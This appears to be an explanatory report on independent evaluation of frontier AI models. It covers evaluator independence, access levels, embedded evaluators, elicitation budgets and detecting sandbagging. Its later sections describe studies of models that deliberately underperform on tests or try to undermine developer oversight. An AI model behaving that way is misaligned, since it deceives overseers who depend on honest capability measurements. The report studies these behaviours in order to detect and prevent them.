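Readers can examine the ratings and rubrics that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1, but when a cleared agency does the testing, they may get only the developer's statement that it took place. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on nuclear or radiological evaluations.

If a developer says that an agency tested its model but doesn't give the outcome, that is no evidence that the model is safe, because the developer could truthfully say the same thing whatever the agency found. A statement that the agency was satisfied is better, but it is still testimony, so the reader has to trust that the agency's test could detect the capability it was looking for, that the agency reached the stated conclusion, and that the developer would have disclosed a bad result.

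The earlier Bayesian example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose again that 30% of models are dangerous, and that a cleared test misses 10% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the public always learns the true result, a favourable report leaves a 4.3% probability that the model is dangerous. Now suppose that half of all unfavourable results stay secret, and that in those cases the developer publishes the same reassuring sentence it would publish after a favourable result. The sentence would then appear for 55% of dangerous models and 97.5% of harmless ones. The public should therefore put the probability of danger at 19.5% after reading it, so secrecy removes most of the test's value to outsiders even though the test is just as accurate.

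Publishing the test questions and the model's answers in full might help someone build a weapon. An outsider with access to the secret material could instead publish a conclusion. The review of the Mythos 5.1 decision recommends giving an assessor all the non-public data behind a risk judgement and the chance to ask follow-up questions, and cites SecureBio's work on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example. The public would still have to rely on testimony, but it would come from an outsider who has seen the evidence.

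### The STREAM reporting standard

Much of what outsiders need to know about a test is not secret. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmarks, along with model examples of good reporting. It is meant both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for judging existing reports. The criteria fall into six categories:

| Category | Example of what a developer should report |
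|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which score would indicate a capability of concern |
| Test construction and grading | Who graded the answers and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model was tested, and with what safeguards |
| Model performance | The average score and its uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | How people did on the same test |
| Interpretation of results | How the scores led to the overall conclusion about risk |

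The first category addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that readers can't tell what higher score would have changed Anthropic's decision. A developer that states the score that would change its decision before testing also can't freely reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predated STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without the checklist. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all were weak on examples of test material and on the exact elicitation conditions. An example question would let an outside biologist judge whether a test concerns a real obstacle to making a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

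STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, but expert red teaming and planning exercises mattered more in Anthropic's CB-2 decisions. Many of STREAM's questions also apply to these exercises. A developer could report how many experts took part, how it chose them, what experience they had, how long they worked and how much they disagreed. Anthropic already included its scoring rubric and the individual ratings in the Mythos 5.1 card, although readers have to infer the size of the panel.

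Cleared agencies could answer similar questions without revealing any test items. An agency could state in its own name which version of the model it tested, how long the work took, whether it had set a threshold beforehand and whether the model crossed it. If the agency committed in advance to publishing that statement whatever the outcome, the public would no longer have to rely on the developer to disclose a bad result. In the worked example, the probability of danger is 19.5% without that commitment and 4.3% with it.

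## Evaluator independence and access

An evaluator's independence includes a commitment to publish a result whatever it is. Developers tend to call an evaluator independent if it is a separate organisation, but a separate organisation can still depend on the developer for income, access to the model, permission to publish and future work. A reader can check most of these dependencies separately.

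### Five parts of independence

The most familiar threats to an evaluator's independence are ownership and payment. An evaluator that holds shares in the developer, or earns a bonus when a model passes, profits from a favourable result. Rules against both remove that bias, but the developer still chooses whom to hire. Even if it pays the same fee whatever the result, it can give its next contract to the most lenient firm, so every evaluator has a reason to please it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend standard terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for favourable auditors. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors in either direction.

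An evaluator that chooses what to test can examine areas the developer would prefer to leave untested. The developer can prevent this by limiting the scope in advance. For example, it might let the evaluator test anything related to cyberattacks but nothing related to biology, where the model is more dangerous. The resulting report would be honest but would miss the problem. A reader should therefore find out who set the scope and whether the evaluator could widen it after noticing something odd. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need this power.

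When the evaluator controls the methods, the developer cannot lower the score through the way the test is run. But the developer can easily get around this, because it supplies the model. Even if an evaluator writes its own tasks and builds its own tools, the developer may give it a version that refuses dangerous requests and limit the number of attempts. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success in 200 attempts, but only a 33% chance in 20.

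The right to publish addresses the bias in the earlier example of the cleared agency, where half of all bad results stayed secret. But a developer can grant this right and still control what readers learn by removing the evidence but leaving the conclusion, delaying the report until after the model's release, or treating everything its staff told the evaluator as confidential.

Finally, an evaluator that fears a lawsuit or the loss of its funding may soften its findings without being asked. A contract can rule out lawsuits over unwelcome conclusions, but the developer can still retaliate by letting the arrangement lapse. Freedom from retaliation is the hardest part to check, because self-censorship leaves no trace in a report. The best sign is probably a past case in which the evaluator published something unwelcome and kept its access.

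### How access affects missed capabilities

Independent evaluators are more likely to report what they find, but they can miss problems if their access is limited. With poor access, even a completely independent team may honestly report that it saw nothing dangerous in a dangerous model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide access to the model into three types:

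- With black-box access, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they see all of its internal workings and can train the model further.

Each added form of access removes one way an evaluator could miss a capability. An evaluator who can test only the public product may mistake a refusal for inability, so a version without refusals and filters better shows what the model can do. The model's written reasoning can also show whether it failed at a task or declined to do it. Output probabilities make scores less noisy. Access to internal states helps evaluators attack the model more effectively, and further training can bring out an ability that ordinary requests don't reveal.

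An evaluator who has seen the developer's own results and methods can look for gaps in them. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, and fix and rerun faulty ones, which also reduces false alarms. The time available ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine model access and information, and match them to three standards in the European Union's code of practice. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

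| Access level | Model access | Information | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation's result |

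The paper presents a taxonomy and reviews other research rather than reporting an experiment. It gives good reasons to expect that evaluators with more access will miss less, but it is a poor basis for estimating the improvement. The benefit also depends on the evaluator's competence, since permission to train a model further is of little use to a team that has never done it.

### What an auditor takes on trust

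The access levels describe what an evaluator gets for tests of one model. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of a developer's wider safety practices by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system, so it has to trust that the information is accurate and complete.
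- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The auditor relies less on the company's statements but still takes some on trust.
- AAL-3 leaves fewer assumptions unchecked, but the auditor still can't fully exclude deception about something important.
- AAL-4 allows the auditor to rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues think all frontier developers should begin at AAL-1 and the leading companies should soon reach AAL-2. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, every favourable outside report on a frontier developer currently depends partly on the developer's good faith, whether or not the report mentions it.

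Good access doesn't guarantee high assurance. An evaluator with white-box access to a model could still have only the developer's word that it is the model the public will use.

Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain work from the proposal. But Brundage and colleagues ask for a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also want an audit's findings to expire automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold.

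### The commitments of September 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He immediately committed Anthropic to the plan, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

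The plan drew immediate criticism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered the question with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that accountants with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought METR had too few staff and objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, whereas a bank can't revoke its regulator's authority.

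On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations set out what they thought credible arrangements would need. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has five conditions:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to their findings.
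2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and encourages them to say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak promptly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.
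5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The conditions cover all five parts of independence to some degree. They are weakest on the choice of what to test, because the letter calls for work on "priority risk areas" without specifying who picks them.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, while Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez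 Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work. This arguably fits the intellectual property exception in the Forum's letter, so even an arrangement that met the letter's conditions might leave the public without the main evidence, at least for a while.

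METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without the table, readers might have assumed that METR's conclusions rested only on the published evidence. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, which mattered here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

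On the same day, METR published the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence against the suspicion that METR's ties would keep it from contradicting the company in public. The objection about authority remains, since METR can't overrule Anthropic.

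### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced pilots with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a separate assessment of monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
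| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the needs of each assessment. Mowshowitz accepts that this may satisfy the White House Accord, a weaker commitment, and hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire is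 formally independent, but the prospect of a purchase on that scale could influence an evaluator more than any fee.

The agreement with Apollo Research has unusually specific rules on publication. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them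 as an essential part of the pilot.

All four assessments concern alignment and monitoring, and none mainly measures what OpenAI's models could help people do with biology or cyberattacks. The pilots therefore give little direct support to an inability argument about those hazards. Apollo's work could support one part of such an argument, the claim that a low score did not come from sandbagging. A finding that models try to undermine oversight would make that claim harder to believe.

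### Three views of what embedded evaluators should do

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days after the Forum's letter, treats embedded evaluation mainly as a way to study how companies use their own models. It examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends starting with three areas:

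- how the company monitors AI agents that work inside it
- which permissions and security controls those agents have
- whether the models are aligned

It calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. OpenAI's first pilots are closer to single inspections. A six-week visit can establish how good a set of tests was in November, but not whether the company kept using them.

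In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publishes the result. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI applies this approach to four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The approach suits a safety case well because each claim could appear in the argument, and a negative finding would show which claim had failed. Apollo warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

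In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, doubts that verification should come first. Cotra writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. An evaluator who checks only those claims therefore lets the developer choose what to test. Cotra would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses, investigate them as scientists would, and publish as much of the evidence as possible.

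Publishing the evidence would also help readers judge the evaluator. Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could check its scientific judgement. They could then recognise a lenient evaluator more easily, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring one. Cotra concedes that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

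Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test, which partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but they cover a narrow set of risks. An evaluator could combine the two approaches by testing a developer's stated claims and reserving part of its time for questions the developer didn't raise.

### Security, confidentiality and the critics

Developers have serious reasons to limit what evaluators see, and Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. An evaluator who can study the safety filters may learn how to get past them, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Even the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry technical knowledge from one to another, and Apollo and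 METR have each examined models from more than one company. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff time.

Other industries have remedies for most of these problems. A developer can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically, log every file they open, and show them sensitive documents only in a secure room. It can let them run advanced tests through an interface without giving them the model's weights, and name a staff member to coordinate the visit. Charnock and colleagues conclude that such measures can probably contain the risks, and the autumn agreements suggest that at least two developers now partly agree.

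But these measures protect against leaks through the evaluator, while the redactions in METR's report concerned material the evaluator wanted to publish. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It says evaluators can see this information privately and share reasoned conclusions. That gives the evaluator a much better basis for judgement, but the public still has to rely on the evaluator's testimony, as with the cleared agencies.

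Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection in its title. The statement that METR had employee-like access would be true whatever METR had found, just like the bare statement that an agency tested a model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

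In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online journal Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. If oversight requires the power to stop or change something, publication alone can't provide it. An embedded evaluator can supply information to boards, regulators and the public, but they decide whether to act on it. The Forum's letter expresses a similar view of the limits of embedding. Its signatories, including Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology in a personal capacity, want embedding to complement public transparency and wider access for independent researchers, not to replace them.

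The critics are right that access proves nothing about a model, but full publication could cause harm, as developers argue, especially in biology or security. The remaining dispute is over who decides which evidence is too dangerous or valuable to publish. A developer that decides alone can use a good reason for secrecy to hide an embarrassing fact, and an outsider would struggle to tell a justified redaction from a self-serving one. A neutral person with access to the full report could address this problem by reviewing each redaction, without making the information public.

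Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models. One existing tool is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that can process data without revealing it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably have to handle very large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before companies can rely on them widely. The tools also suit a defined test better than an open-ended investigation of how a company behaves.

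### Whether companies act on outside findings

An independent evaluation can inform readers even if the developer ignores it, but it can make models safer only if someone responds to the findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded.

Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

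The researchers found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted as adequate only if the company had publicly described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The study found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

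The 86% figure shows how seldom a reader can verify that a company responded to a finding. The share of findings that companies left unaddressed may be much lower, because a company may fix a weakness without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the outsiders who found the weakness. In security work, it may have good reason to keep quiet. Casper also co-wrote several of the proposals for wider access, including those by Charnock and colleagues and by GovAI, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the classification.

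The missing record is still a problem for readers of a safety case, because an adverse finding is a defeater and, without a documented fix, they can't tell whether the developer has dealt with it. The study ends just before the September commitments, so it is a useful baseline. If embedded evaluators have more influence than earlier ones, a repeat of the study in a year or two should find a larger share of documented responses. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs, transport and finance.

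### A shallow independent test and a deep conflicted one

Readers often have to choose between trusting an independent team that saw little of a model and a dependent team that saw nearly everything. As in the earlier example of the cleared agency, suppose that 30% of models are dangerous and that both teams wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. The independent team has shallow access and misses 40% of dangerous models, but it always publishes what it finds. The dependent team has deep access and misses only 10%, but it replaces some of its bad results with reassuring statements.

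| What the reader learns | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Favourable report from the independent team | 15.3% |
| Favourable report from the conflicted team, which hides no bad results | 4.3% |
| Favourable report from the conflicted team, which hides half of them | 19.5% |
| Favourable reports from both, where the conflicted team hides half | 9.2% |

The two reports are equally reassuring if the conflicted team hides about a third of its bad results. If it hides more, the independent team's shallow test is better evidence. Readers rarely know how much the conflicted team hides, but a good description of the independent team's access shows them roughly what that team could have missed. The figure for both reports assumes that the teams' errors are unrelated, and it would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same well-hidden capability.

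Bad news is more credible than good news from either team. If the independent team reports a dangerous capability, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to 84%. If the conflicted team publishes such a warning, the probability rises to 89%, even if that team hides half of its bad results, because it has no motive to invent them. A shallow test can therefore provide much stronger evidence against an inability argument than for it.

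The two weaknesses also need different remedies. If the independent team missed a capability, someone has to test the model again with better access, because learning more about the team's honesty won't reveal what it missed. The conflicted team has already tested the model more deeply, and it can give its transcripts and records to people with no stake in the result. If those reviewers are free to publish what they find, the deeper test keeps much of its value despite the conflict of interest. But if the developer controls what they see or publish, the shallower test may be more useful to the public.

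## Elicitation effort

An evaluator with full access to a model can still stop testing too soon. This matters most when an argument that the model lacks an ability depends on a low score, because a single success proves an ability however little effort the testers made.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, such as one that includes a French dictionary in a test of translating French words. Testers can prove possession with one reasonable prompt that works, but to prove absence they would have to rule out every prompt that nobody has thought of, so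 in practice they can only show that a good search found nothing.

### What testers can put effort into

Testers can improve the prompts, tools and agent software, make repeated attempts, train the model further and remove its refusals. They can also raise the computing budget so that each attempt can use more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Specialists can spend hours reading failed runs to find out what went wrong and improve the setup.

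AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

The right number of attempts depends partly on whether an attacker could recognise a success. A hacker can see at once whether an attack worked and discard the failures, but someone following a laboratory protocol may need days of work to learn that it was wrong. The checklist in *model evals for dangerous capabilities* calls for many attempts where they fit the threat, as in coding, and allows weaker methods elsewhere, such as picking the best of several answers.

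### A procedure for eliciting enough

METR (2024) wrote a procedure for elicitation, designed mainly for tests of whether models can act autonomously:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best agent software available.
2. Run it on a development set, which contains tasks for practice only, and read the failed runs.
3. Sort the failures. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, as when the model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of budget.
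4. Fix the spurious failures, try to fix the others, and run the tasks again.
5. Stop when no spurious failures remain and the team has either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five biggest and found new types still appearing.
6. Run the model on a separate test set. Correct any spurious failures there, or count those runs as successes, but leave the real failures.
7. Declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries.

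The separate test set guards against fitting the prompts and software too closely to the practice tasks, which could make the model do worse on new tasks than it would with a simpler setup.

The stopping rule keeps the work manageable for a small team, but the team may stop while new types of failure are still appearing, when more work might well raise the score. The procedure also depends on sorting failures correctly. METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that a team will underestimate the model if it treats a fixable failure as real, and may overestimate it if it treats a real failure as spurious. When METR published the procedure, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

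Evaluators need a separate stopping rule to account for chance variation between runs. In an accompanying protocol, METR (2024) suggested repeating the runs until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for checking more than once. It suggested that developers who can't reach that point treat the model as above the threshold. The protocol also set a minimum computing budget for each task of twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

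Later guidance treats elicitation more like a scientific experiment. In its 2025 protocol, AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent test material from leaking into training, and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. Publishing the failures would also help outsiders, because a reader who sees only the successes can't tell how many other techniques the team tried. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance has no stopping rule, so a team could follow it and stop while every change was still raising the score, although a reader with the team's records would be able to see this.

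### How much scores change

Some of the clearest measurements come from cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget for each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern, with no plateau, for seven models attacking two simulated networks.

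A larger token budget can also change what a result means in practice. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures cyber tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

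*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than cybersecurity. It reports tests of six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same agent software throughout. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
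|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

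The small gain on TerminalBench came from a budget increase of little more than a third. Relative to its size, that increase helped almost as much as the one on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI's summary of this research gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the sample had only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

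Scores also depended on how a model could use its budget. When McFadyen and colleagues let models revise and resubmit their answers, average scores rose by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Part of that gain came from telling the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

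### Two curves with the same final score

Suppose two developers each spend 200 hours eliciting a model's ability on a cyber test where 30% would be a dangerous score. Both models finish at 20%, and the developers also record scores at smaller budgets.

| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 4% |
| 2 million | 17% | 8% |
| 4 million | 20% | 12% |
| 8 million | 20% | 16% |
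| 16 million | 20% | 20% |

Model A stopped improving at 4 million tokens, which supports the claim that a larger budget alone would not take it to 30%. Model B gained four points with every doubling. If that continued, it would reach 30% after two and a half more doublings, at about 90 million tokens. Its 20% score is a lower bound on its ability, so that score can't support an inability argument if an attacker could use a larger budget.

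"We spent 200 hours" is process evidence, and it is true of both models. Only the curve, which is a measurement, distinguishes them. McFadyen and colleagues read such curves by taking the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converting it to a rate per tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if that rate is below one percentage point. Model A's rate is zero, and model B's is about 13 percentage points.

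Even a flat stretch doesn't rule out a small true gain. If the developer made 100 attempts with model A, 80 had not succeeded by 8 million tokens, and none of those succeeded by 16 million. If the attempts are independent, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true gain of up to about three percentage points per doubling of tokens. With 1,000 attempts and the same percentages, the limit falls to about 0.3 points.

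Developers could draw a similar curve for expert labour by saving the agent software after 25, 50, 100 and 200 hours of work and running each version on tasks the engineers had not seen. The number of hours alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would add. Neither does a pass rate alone, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post from AISI, observes.

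### When a flat curve misleads

A performance curve can flatten because the model has reached its limit or because the test setup keeps the model from using a larger budget. The setup might cap the number of steps, impose a time limit or handle long records poorly. If the software stops an agent after 30 steps, for example, the agent can't use any tokens it has left.

One kind of effort can also stop helping when another kind still would. On HealthBench, raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million barely improved performance. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts and kept the best answer, the pass rate (the share of answers scoring above the median) rose from 50% to 78%. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that more effort would not help.

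The higher figure may overstate what a user would get, because the testers used a grader to help pick the best answer. When they scored each run by its first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. A small pilot suggested that a model could recover much of the difference on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers itself. Both figures are useful if the developer explains which user each one represents.

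A budget large enough for one model may be too small for the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while the newer models' scores generally kept improving at larger budgets.

### Testing elicitation on hidden abilities

Flat curves show that the testers' methods stopped producing gains, but not whether better methods would have found more. Researchers can check this by hiding an ability in a model and testing whether elicitation recovers it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Prompting with the password reveals the model's actual ability, which testers without the password then try to match.

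The experiments used small models, with about 7 billion parameters. Training on worked examples usually recovered the ability, but the number and quality of the examples mattered:

| Task or type of example | What training recovered |
|---|---|
| Writing code and solving maths problems | Often most of the hidden performance from one example, and nearly all of it with more |
| Multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only after a few hundred examples |
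| Explaining mistakes in code | Well short of the full ability when the examples were reference answers |
| Examples from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but less than the full ability |

Good examples are hardest to get when the model is better than its testers. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable in that case. Models already outscore the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts. In the experiments, this often recovered most of the hidden performance, provided the model started from reasonably good examples.

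*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), which compares elicitation techniques, also uses models whose abilities are hidden behind passwords. Such models remain the usual way to study the problem, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to deal with than ordinary underelicitation because the model's behaviour works against the testers. A model might sandbag because it is pursuing goals of its own, because a malicious developer trained it to fail tests, or because a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge hid that knowledge instead. If the model can recognise a test, more attempts under the same conditions may only produce more failures.

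*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether specialists could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, two of which did this. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

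Yet training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models. The 160 hours would have looked impressive in a safety case, but that one well-chosen example was more useful. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards isn't proof that the model had been sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know how well the model can do, regardless of why the first score was low.

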